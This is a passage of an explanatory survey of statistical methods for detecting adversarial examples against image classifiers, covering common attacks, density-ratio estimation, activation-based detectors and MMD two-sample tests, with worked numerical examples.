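# Detecting adversarial examples by their statistical departure from clean data: density ratios, mutual information and activation invariants

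## What adversarial examples are and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Some defences build a network that still classifies the altered image correctly. Others leave the network unchanged and add a detector, which labels an input, or a batch of inputs, as clean or adversarial. Detectors became popular because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had gone badly. When Carlini and Wagner surveyed the field in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they knew of no defence that could do so. Statistical detectors look for a measurable difference between altered inputs and clean data.

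### Classifiers and the attacker's problem

A classifier is a function f that assigns an input x to one of several classes. For an image, x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the previous one by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of a layer are its activations. The final layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and serve as probabilities. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

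Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, write the attacker's problem for a clean input x with correct class y essentially as follows:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker uses the loss only to find an input that the classifier gets wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines x + δ as an adversarial example if it lies within the budget, is a valid image, and receives a class other than y, given that the classifier had x right. An attack is targeted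 if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

The subscript p stands for the norm that measures the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. None matches human perception exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such budgets a highly limited model of real attackers, but add that a system that fails under them will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

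Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard account of why such a small change is enough, which is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 can shift the sum by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

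### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows from that argument. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each pixel up or down by ε, according to the gradient's sign: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). The attack uses a single step, so it takes little compute and is fairly weak.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind from a random starting point, and after each step moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard. Older papers often use the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. One of the 2017 paper's networks, trained on adversarial examples, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

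The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong class t, with no fixed budget. Its L2 version minimises ‖δ‖² + c·max(max Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ), where Z are the logits of the altered image, the inner maximum runs over all classes except t, and a binary search sets the constant c. The wrong class must lead by a margin of κ. Setting κ = 0 leaves the image just across the decision boundary, while a larger κ pushes it deeper into the wrong class. A detector that looks for borderline inputs may then miss it.

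AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one looks for a minimal change to the input, and one uses random search without gradients. On 49 deterministic models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The gain comes largely from using different kinds of attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, the PGD version that raises cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22%.

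### Datasets and the scale of budgets

Three image collections recur in the experiments. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet's images are much closer to ordinary photographs and fall into 1,000 classes. One common network takes them as 299 by 299 pixel inputs.

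Papers quote budgets in two notations, which makes it hard to see how much the budgets differ. Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step an image file can record is 1/255 of the full range.

| L∞ budget | On the 0-to-1 scale | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, usual value | 0.3 | about 77 |
| MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | about 64 |
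| CIFAR-10, usual value | 0.031 | 8 |
| ImageNet, usual value | 0.016 | 4 |
| Smallest in Zhou and colleagues' tests | 0.004 | 1 |

The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget because MNIST pixels record little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after large changes. The budget also has an upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

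Early papers often used larger perturbations, which tend to leave a bigger statistical trace. A detector's success on MNIST at 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that it will work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Carlini and Wagner retrained two early detectors in their 2017 survey, both caught about 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they had to wrongly flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones.

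### The parts of a detector

A detector can observe the raw pixels, the activations of one or several layers, the logits, or how any of these change when the defender adds random noise. It then computes a test statistic from what it observes, a single number meant to differ between clean and adversarial inputs. A clean reference, usually a set of images known to be unaltered, shows which values are normal. The detector flags an input whose statistic passes a set threshold.

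Some detectors judge one input at a time, and others judge a batch. A batch detector runs a two-sample test to decide whether a set of incoming queries comes from the same distribution as the clean reference. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the defender queues recent queries and runs the test whenever enough have accumulated. To set the threshold, the defender pools the reference and the queries, splits the pool at random many times, and recomputes the test statistic for each split. If all the queries are clean, the original split between reference and queries should look like the random ones, so a threshold that only 5% of random splits exceed gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

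An alarm of this kind applies to the whole batch, so the defender cannot tell which inputs caused it, and a single adversarial image among many clean ones may go undetected. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, regarded this as the main limitation of statistical tests, because one input is too little data to estimate a distribution from. To detect individual adversarial inputs, they added a class to the classifier and trained it to assign adversarial examples to it.

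That extra class also illustrates a second division, between supervised detectors, which learn from adversarial examples, and unsupervised ones, which learn from clean data alone. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes reviews that divide detectors this way. A supervised detector can recognise the attacks in its training set very well but fail on others. An unsupervised detector does not depend on a list of attacks, but it responds to anything unusual. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger their test.

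### Measures of performance

*RAID* (2020), a paper on a detector that uses randomness, gives the usual definitions of true and false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%.

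Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

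The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 5%, and everything after that, has an AUC of 0.95, yet it is useless to an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean inputs. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) rejects the AUC as impractical and instead evaluates detectors at a true positive rate of 99%. That paper counts clean inputs as the positives, whereas papers more commonly count adversarial inputs as the positives. Its 99% therefore means that 99% of correctly classified clean inputs pass, which is a false positive rate of 1% in the more common usage.

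Papers also differ in which adversarial inputs they count. An altered image that the classifier still labels correctly does no damage, so *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* counts only successful attacks on images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. Grosse and colleagues report adversarial inputs that are still labelled correctly separately from those that are detected.

For batch detectors, the corresponding measure is test power, the probability that the test detects a difference when there is one. Power depends heavily on batch size. Zhou and colleagues measured it for a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, and found 91% with batches of 100 adversarial images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. These percentages are for whole batches, so they can't be compared with true positive rates for single images.

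### What the attacker knows

Much of the early evidence on detectors comes from oblivious attacks, in which the attacker has every weight of the classifier and computes exact gradients, but attacks as though no detector existed. Carlini and Wagner call an attacker who is unaware of the detector a zero-knowledge adversary. Their perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters. Their limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters, and so must build a substitute to practise on.

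In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to fool the classifier and evade detection at the same time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the defence is completely specified, and that if the defender then changes the defence, the evaluation must start again.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying only attackers who are unaware of the defence, and describe success against them as a bare minimum. They reason from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a replaceable key secret. Running a standard package such as AutoAttack does not test a detector against an attacker who knows about it, since AutoAttack was built to fool classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen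 published defences whose designers had already tried to evaluate them against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to the defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be designed for each defence. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker it was measured against.

### The founding hypothesis

Statistical detection rests on an idea that Grosse and colleagues stated in 2017, that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than the training data. They supported it with experiments and an argument. Each class has an unknown real distribution of inputs, and a classifier learns an approximation of it from a finite training set. A picture of a 7 that has been altered to fool the classifier is still a picture of a 7, so it is consistent with the real distribution. They reasoned that it cannot follow the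 learned distribution, because the classifier would then have labelled it correctly. A consistent two-sample test, which finds any difference between distributions given enough data, should therefore be able to separate adversarial examples from training data.

The reasoning has two weaknesses. Classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered test images, so an error alone does not indicate an attack. Two distributions can also differ too little for any sample of practical size to reveal the difference. Grosse and colleagues tested experimentally how large a sample was needed, found that 50 inputs were enough in most of their tests, and limited the claim to the attack algorithms that existed at the time.

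That limit mattered because the attacker controls the distribution of adversarial examples. They acknowledge in a footnote to their own paper that optimisation-based attacks, which take more computation, can defeat the approach. Carlini and Wagner tested it along with other detectors and concluded more broadly that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

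## Density ratios between clean and adversarial inputs

If adversarial examples follow a different distribution from clean data, as Grosse and colleagues proposed, a detector needs a way to turn that difference into a score for a particular input. When both distributions are known, the density ratio is the best such score. Let p_a(x) be the probability density of adversarial inputs at the point x, and p_b(x) the density of clean inputs there. The ratio is

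r(x) = p_a(x) / p_b(x)

A density ratio of 3 at an input x means that inputs like x are three times as common among adversarial inputs as among clean ones. But x is still probably clean if attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a ratio of 3 raises the probability that x is adversarial from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

### The limit on any detector

Any detector that judges one input at a time flags the inputs in some region R and passes the rest. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of R under p_a, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of R under p_b. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the region where r(x) exceeds a threshold t has the highest TPR of any region with the same FPR.

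The proof is short. Call that region R*, and let R be the region of any rival detector whose false positive rate is no higher. The quantity p_a(x) − t·p_b(x) is positive everywhere inside R* and zero or negative everywhere outside it, so its integral over R* is at least as large as its integral over R:

TPR(R*) − t·FPR(R*) ≥ TPR(R) − t·FPR(R)

Rearranging gives TPR(R*) − TPR(R) ≥ t·(FPR(R*) − FPR(R)). The right-hand side is nonnegative, so the rival detects no more adversarial inputs than R*.

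A similar argument limits the gap between the two rates. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is the integral of p_a(x) − p_b(x) over the flagged region, which is largest when the region contains exactly the points where r(x) is above 1. The maximum is the total variation distance between the distributions:

TV = ½ ∫ |p_a(x) − p_b(x)| dx

Each density encloses an area of 1, so the area between the curves where p_a is higher equals the area between them where p_b is higher. Each is half of the total area between the curves, which is the total variation distance. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, and processing the input cannot increase it. A detector that reads a network's activations still flags some set of inputs, so it is subject to the same limit as a detector that reads the inputs directly.

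### A worked example

Suppose a detector observes a single number x. For clean inputs, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For adversarial inputs, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is still 1. Dividing the adversarial density by the clean density gives r(x) = exp(0.5x − 0.125).

| x | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(x) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 2.40 | 3.96 |

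The ratio passes 1 at x = 0.25, halfway between the means. A detector that flags everything above that point catches 59.9% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 40.1% of clean ones. The difference, 0.20, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so no detector can achieve a larger difference. Limiting false alarms to 5% of clean inputs requires raising the threshold to 1.645, where the detector catches about 13% of adversarial inputs.

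Now suppose the detector receives 100 independent inputs, either all clean or all adversarial. The ratio for the batch is the product of the 100 individual ratios, and this product depends only on the average of the inputs. That average has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, so the midpoint of 0.25 lies 2.5 standard deviations from each mean. The detector now catches 99.4% of adversarial batches and flags 0.6% of clean ones, a difference of 0.99.

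The gain depends on the whole batch being adversarial. If only ten of the 100 inputs are, the expected average is 0.05, which is half a standard deviation above the clean value. A test on the average then again achieves a difference of only 0.20. A detector can therefore have a high detection rate for batches even when the signal in each input is very weak.

### Estimating the ratio from samples

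In practice nobody knows the density of natural images or of adversarial ones, and the defender has only samples. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them tends to magnify estimation errors, according to *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024). If the clean density is the denominator and its true value at a point is 0.002, underestimating it by 0.001 doubles the ratio.

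Estimating the ratio directly avoids this. The method that matters most here is unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), from Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*. It models the ratio as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps:

r̂(x) = Σ αₗ K(x, cₗ), where K(x, c) = exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2σ²)

The function K is a kernel, a measure of similarity that equals 1 when x and c coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The centres cₗ are points from the numerator's sample, at most 100 of them in the original experiments, because the ratio is largest where that sample is dense. The weights αₗ should minimise the squared error of the estimate, averaged over clean inputs:

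½ ∫ (r̂(x) − r(x))² p_b(x) dx = ½ ∫ r̂(x)² p_b(x) dx − ∫ r̂(x) r(x) p_b(x) dx + ½ ∫ r(x)² p_b(x) dx

The defender can minimize this error without knowing the ratio r. In the middle term, r(x)·p_b(x) equals p_a(x), so the term is the average of r̂ over adversarial inputs. The last term does not depend on the weights and can be dropped. The two remaining terms are averages that the defender can compute from samples.

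Let H be the matrix whose entry (ℓ, m) is the average of K(x, cₗ)·K(x, cₘ) over the clean sample, and let h be the vector whose entry ℓ is the average of K(x, cₗ) over the adversarial sample. With a penalty λ that keeps the weights small, the objective becomes

½ αᵀHα − hᵀα + (λ/2) αᵀα

Setting its derivative to zero gives α = (H + λI)⁻¹h, where I is the identity matrix. Kanamori and colleagues then replace any negative weights with zero, since a density ratio cannot be negative. They choose σ and λ by cross-validation, fitting the weights on part of the data and computing the objective on the rest.

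Kanamori and colleagues tested the method on normal distributions with 1 to 20 dimensions, far fewer than the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit image. The error from dividing two separate density estimates rose sharply with the number of dimensions. Their method was about as accurate as the best alternative, logistic regression, and five to ten times faster, including the time to choose σ and λ. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) still treats it as the natural baseline for direct estimation under squared loss, but replaces the kernels with a neural network under added constraints.

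An ordinary classifier trained to tell clean from adversarial inputs also estimates the density ratio. Suppose it sees equal numbers of each and assigns input x a probability D(x) of being adversarial. Apart from a constant factor, its expected cross-entropy loss at x is −p_a(x)·log D(x) − p_b(x)·log(1 − D(x)). The loss is smallest at D(x) = p_a(x) / (p_a(x) + p_b(x)), which makes D(x) / (1 − D(x)) equal to r(x). The classifier's logit is then the logarithm of the density ratio. *Stabilizing Subject Transfer in EEG Classification with Divergence Estimation* (2023) uses this result on recordings of brain activity. In the worked example, logistic regression would recover a weight of 0.5 and a constant of −0.125. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori put logistic regression and least-squares fitting in a single framework for estimating density ratios.

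Supervised detectors, including the classifier to which Grosse and colleagues added an extra class, thus in effect estimate a density ratio. They can fail on attacks outside their training set because a different attack has a different adversarial density p_a. *AED-PADA* (2024) attributes existing detectors' poor generalisation to their typically being trained on a single known attack.

### Gondara's experiments with pixel ratios

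*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates* (Gondara, 2017) applies uLSIF directly to pixels to compare a sample of real images with a sample of suspect ones. The estimated ratio should be close to 1 if both samples come from the same distribution, and further from 1 if the suspect images are adversarial. Gondara puts the density of the real images in the numerator, so the ratio is the inverse of r(x) defined above.

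Each run uses three samples of 100 images from the test set: real images, adversarial images, and the unaltered originals of those adversarial images. Gondara estimates the density ratio of the real images to the adversarial images, then of the real images to the originals, and reports the mean of each over 100 runs. For colour images, the method estimates a ratio for each of the red, green and blue channels and also averages the three.

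Besides FGSM, the experiments include a targeted gradient-sign attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by large amounts.

| Images and attack | Budget ε | Real over adversarial | Real over real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.3 | 20.70 | 1.30 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.5 | 33.43 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, channel average | 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
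| CIFAR-10, FGSM, channel average | 0.3 | 25.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, channel average | 0.05 | 10.00 | 1.03 |
| MNIST, JSMA | none | 2.34 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA, channel average | none | 2.45 | 1.01 |

The separate colour channels gave similar results. For FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, the ratio was 2.15 for red, 1.90 for green and 1.66 for blue, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for real images. At the same budget, Gondara also reduced both samples together from 80 images to 10, and reports that their means still differed at every size.

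A further test on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, kept the real sample at 100 images but reduced the suspect sample to one. The mean ratio was 22.16 for a single adversarial image and 6.48 for a single clean one. Gondara concludes that the method can detect even a single adversarial example.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because every result is a difference between means. Gondara gives no threshold, detection rate or false positive rate. The 95% confidence intervals measure how precisely the mean is estimated from 100 runs. More runs would narrow them without making any one batch easier to classify.

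The intervals allow a rough estimate of the missing rates. A 95% interval for a mean of 100 runs normally extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the standard deviation of individual runs is about five times that half-width. For MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.41 for adversarial batches and 0.46 for clean ones, while the means differ by 0.51. If the ratios were normally distributed, a threshold midway between the means would miss about 27% of adversarial batches and wrongly flag 29% of clean ones, even though each adversarial batch contains 100 altered images. With a single suspect image at a budget of 0.3, it would miss about 11% and wrongly flag 12%. These estimates indicate only the scale of the errors, because the ratios cannot fall below zero and so cannot be normally distributed with a mean of 6.48 and a standard deviation of 6.6.

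Those budgets are also large. Gondara's smallest FGSM budget on CIFAR-10 is more than three times the usual 0.031. At 0.3, FGSM on MNIST can turn black background pixels visibly grey, a change that a much simpler statistic would also detect. The results do not show whether the method works at the budgets that later research adopted.

The ratio for clean data also moves away from 1 as the sample shrinks. On MNIST it was about 1.3 with 100 suspect images, 1.87 with five, 2.15 with three and 6.48 with one. A defender would have to set a separate threshold for each sample size, since a rule that treats any ratio far from 1 as an attack would flag most single clean images.

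Gondara also does not explain how uLSIF's ratios at individual points become the single number that the tables give for each pair of samples, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know. The only averaging rule in the paper combines the three colour channels. The choice of distribution to average over matters. The true ratio averages to 1 over the denominator's distribution whenever that distribution covers the numerator's, because multiplying the ratio by the denominator's density gives back the numerator's density, which integrates to 1. Averaging over the numerator's distribution gives a number above 1 whenever the two distributions differ, about 1.28 in the worked example. Gondara's figures look more like the second average, but Gondara does not confirm this.

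Gondara also modified FGSM to preserve the density ratio. The procedure generates a batch of adversarial images, compares the mean real-over-adversarial ratio with the mean real-over-real ratio, and lowers ε until the difference is within a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.05, the images still fooled the model, and its accuracy rose only slightly. This simple attack only shrinks the perturbation and does not search for a direction that the detector would miss, but it shows that an attack can succeed without changing the ratio much.

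### Modelling clean data in feature space

A ratio detector needs a model of p_a, but the attacker can change p_a. Many detectors therefore model only clean data and flag inputs that have low density under that model. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) thresholds the ratio of the clean and attack likelihoods of a set of features, or uses the clean likelihood alone when no attack examples are available.

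In the worked example, a detector based on the clean density alone detects about 8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 13% for the density ratio. The clean density is low at both ends of the scale, so this detector flags x = −3, although that value is about five times as common among clean inputs as among adversarial ones.

Most of these detectors work on activations, usually those of the last hidden layer. This layer often has far fewer values than the image has pixels, and training has grouped its activations by class. Using activations instead of pixels cannot increase the total variation distance between the clean and adversarial distributions, but it can make their difference easier to estimate from a limited sample.

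**Kernel density.** Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compare an input with the training images of the class that the network predicts. If φ(x) is the vector of last-layer activations, t the predicted class and X_t its training images, the score is

K̂(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the images xᵢ in X_t

The density score is high when the input lies close to many training images of that class. Feinman and colleagues expected that an adversarial image of a 7, misclassified as a 1, would move towards the 1s without quite reaching them. On MNIST, 95.6% of FGSM images had a lower density score than the images they came from, but on CIFAR-10 only 70.1% did.

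Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that the density score fails when the altered input ends up very close to the wrong class's training data. They therefore combined it with a second measure, the variation in the network's output when random units are switched off. Logistic regression on the two measures gave an overall AUC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, but fitting it required adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner later found that the density score alone failed badly against their attack on CIFAR-10. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) report in *When Not to Classify* that 80% of the attacked images in that test had a higher density than the originals.

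**Mahalanobis distance.** Kernel density treats all directions in activation space alike. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much clean activations vary in each direction. Its usual form fits a normal distribution to each class, with its own mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and computes

d² = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 1 on clean images and another, uncorrelated with the first, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Under the normal model, the log density is a constant minus d²/2, where d is the distance, so thresholding the distance is the same as thresholding the class's density. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, describe the best-known detector of this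 kind, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, as supervised. It computes distances at several layers and learns how to weight them from adversarial or other anomalous examples.

**Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).** Two inputs can have the same density around them and still differ in how their neighbours are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space of m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ, so the growth rate gives the dimension. If F(s) is the probability that a clean example lies within distance s of x, the local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of s·F′(s)/F(s) as s shrinks to zero. The estimate from the k nearest neighbours, at distances s₁ to sₖ, is

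LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(sᵢ / sₖ) ]⁻¹

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimensionality of 1.7. Neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because almost all of them appear within a small increase in radius. Ma and colleagues argue that an adversarial example lies slightly off the surface that clean data occupies, with neighbours from more than one class region, and should therefore have a higher dimensionality. In one of their examples, a normal and an adversarial point both have a kernel density of 0.92, but their dimensionalities are 1.53 and 4.36 respectively.

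Their detector computes the estimate at every layer, using the nearest neighbours within a random batch of 100 clean images. A logistic regression trained on adversarial, clean and randomly noisy images then classifies the input from these estimates. A version trained only on the single-step gradient attack still reached an AUC of 0.93 on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, identified two gaps in these tests. They reported that LID was limited when the attacker varied the confidence of the wrong answer and ineffective when the attacker made the adversarial examples on a different network.

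**Joint layer densities.** Miller and colleagues return to a ratio, but one between two classes of clean data. They reason that an adversarial image should look too unusual for the class that the network predicts and too typical of the class it came from. Their detector models the joint density of a layer's activations for each class, and takes the most likely class other than the predicted one as the probable source. The densities of these two classes, scaled to sum to 1, form a pair of probabilities P. The network's own output for the same two classes, scaled in the same way, forms a pair Q. The test statistic is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

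D(P‖Q) = Σ P_c log(P_c / Q_c), summed over the two classes c

Calculating the statistic requires no adversarial examples. If the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.99 and the source class 0.01, while the densities give 0.2 and 0.8, the statistic is about 3.2. If the densities instead give 0.98 and 0.02, close to the network's values, it is about 0.004.

In the basic version, changing the statistic mattered less than this reasoning suggests. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM, with the same kernel density model, the AUC was 0.829 for the new statistic and 0.827 for the density of the predicted class alone. Most of the improvement came from additions to this version. Taking the maximum over several layers, with a better density model for the last hidden layer, raised the AUC to 0.876. Giving more weight to pairs of classes that the network seldom confuses raised it to 0.924. The version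 that Miller and colleagues prefer reached 0.927. It models activations two at a time, so that a few abnormal values are not lost among hundreds of normal ones.

| Detector, AUC on CIFAR-10 | Fitted on adversarial examples | Single-step gradient attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, as tested by Ma and colleagues | Yes | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Kernel density with uncertainty, Feinman and colleagues | Yes | 0.72 | 0.92 |
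| LID, Ma and colleagues | Yes | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Joint densities, activations in pairs, Miller and colleagues | No | 0.93 | 0.91 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the networks, attack settings and clean comparison images all differ. Against the single-step attack, for example, kernel density scored 0.65 in Ma and colleagues' experiment and 0.83 in Miller and colleagues', a gap as large as most of the differences between methods in the table.

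An AUC of 0.91 leaves many errors at practical thresholds. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, Miller and colleagues' detector caught 81% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 12%. Catching 96% raised the false positive rate to 28%. The detector flagged 19% of the clean images that the network misclassified, compared with 12% of all clean images. At the weakest attack setting, the AUC fell to 0.71, though only 31% of those attacks fooled the classifier. Raghuram and colleagues write that density models of this kind are poorly suited to layers with very many activations.

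Both groups also attacked their own detectors with full knowledge of them. Ma and colleagues added LID at one layer to the loss of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, even when the detector used only that layer. The same approach had made kernel density detectors much easier to evade. Miller and colleagues' attack got past both classifier and detector in about 25% of attempts, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 14%. It changed one pixel value at a time in steps of 0.05 and kept each change that helped. This search is cruder than following gradients, so a stronger attacker could well succeed more often.

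## Testing a batch of inputs for a shift in distribution

Detectors that test one input at a time make many errors at practical thresholds. Two-sample tests instead combine the weak signals from a batch of inputs.

### The steps of the test

The defender computes a test statistic T(X, Y) for a reference set X of n clean inputs and a batch Y of m queries. The defender then pools the inputs, randomly splits them R times into sets of size n and m, and recomputes the statistic for each split. If c of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + c) / (R + 1). The test raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below a chosen level α, usually 0.05.

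Zhou and colleagues use 100 shuffles, so their test raises an alarm only if no more than four shuffled values equal or exceed the original. Four such values give a p-value of 5/101, just below 0.05, and a fifth would raise it to 6/101, which is above 0.05.

If every query is clean and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the original value is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 values, so it has a 5/101 chance of being in the top five. This holds for any statistic and any batch size, so the choice of statistic only affects how often the test detects a real attack.

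### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most batch detectors have used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as their statistic. It needs only a kernel k, a measure of similarity between two inputs such as the Gaussian kernel, and so avoids estimating any density. If x and x′ are independent clean inputs and y and y′ are independent queries, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average over the distributions. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, so the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

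A kernel assigns each input a vector in a high-dimensional space, where the inner product of two vectors equals the similarity of the two inputs. The MMD is the distance between the mean vector of the clean inputs and the mean vector of the queries, which is why it is called a mean discrepancy.

Suppose the reference set contains the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the batch contains 3, 4 and 5, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1. Numbers that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.607, which falls to 0.135 for a difference of 2 and 0.011 for a difference of 3. Excluding each number's comparison with itself, the average similarity is 0.449 within each set and 0.101 between the sets. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101, or about 0.70.

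Six numbers can be split into two sets of three in 20 ways. Splitting them into 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5 gives an estimate of −0.50, which can be negative because the estimate leaves out self-comparisons. The original split and the same split with the two sets swapped both give the largest value, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the smallest p-value possible with three numbers in each set, so the test does not detect a shift at the 5% level and would not even if the queries were 300, 400 and 500. With four numbers in each set there are 70 splits, and the p-value can fall to 2/70, or about 0.03.

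### The first experiments

Grosse and colleagues applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel directly to the input features. They estimated the threshold from 10,000 resamplings and used a significance level of 0.05. Their data were MNIST digits, Android applications from the DREBIN malware collection, and MicroRNA, a set of measurements from blood serum samples of people with and without breast cancer.

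They used four attacks. FGSM and JSMA targeted neural networks. The third attack targeted support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, and pushed an input across that boundary. The fourth targeted decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no conditions, and changed the features used in those conditions.
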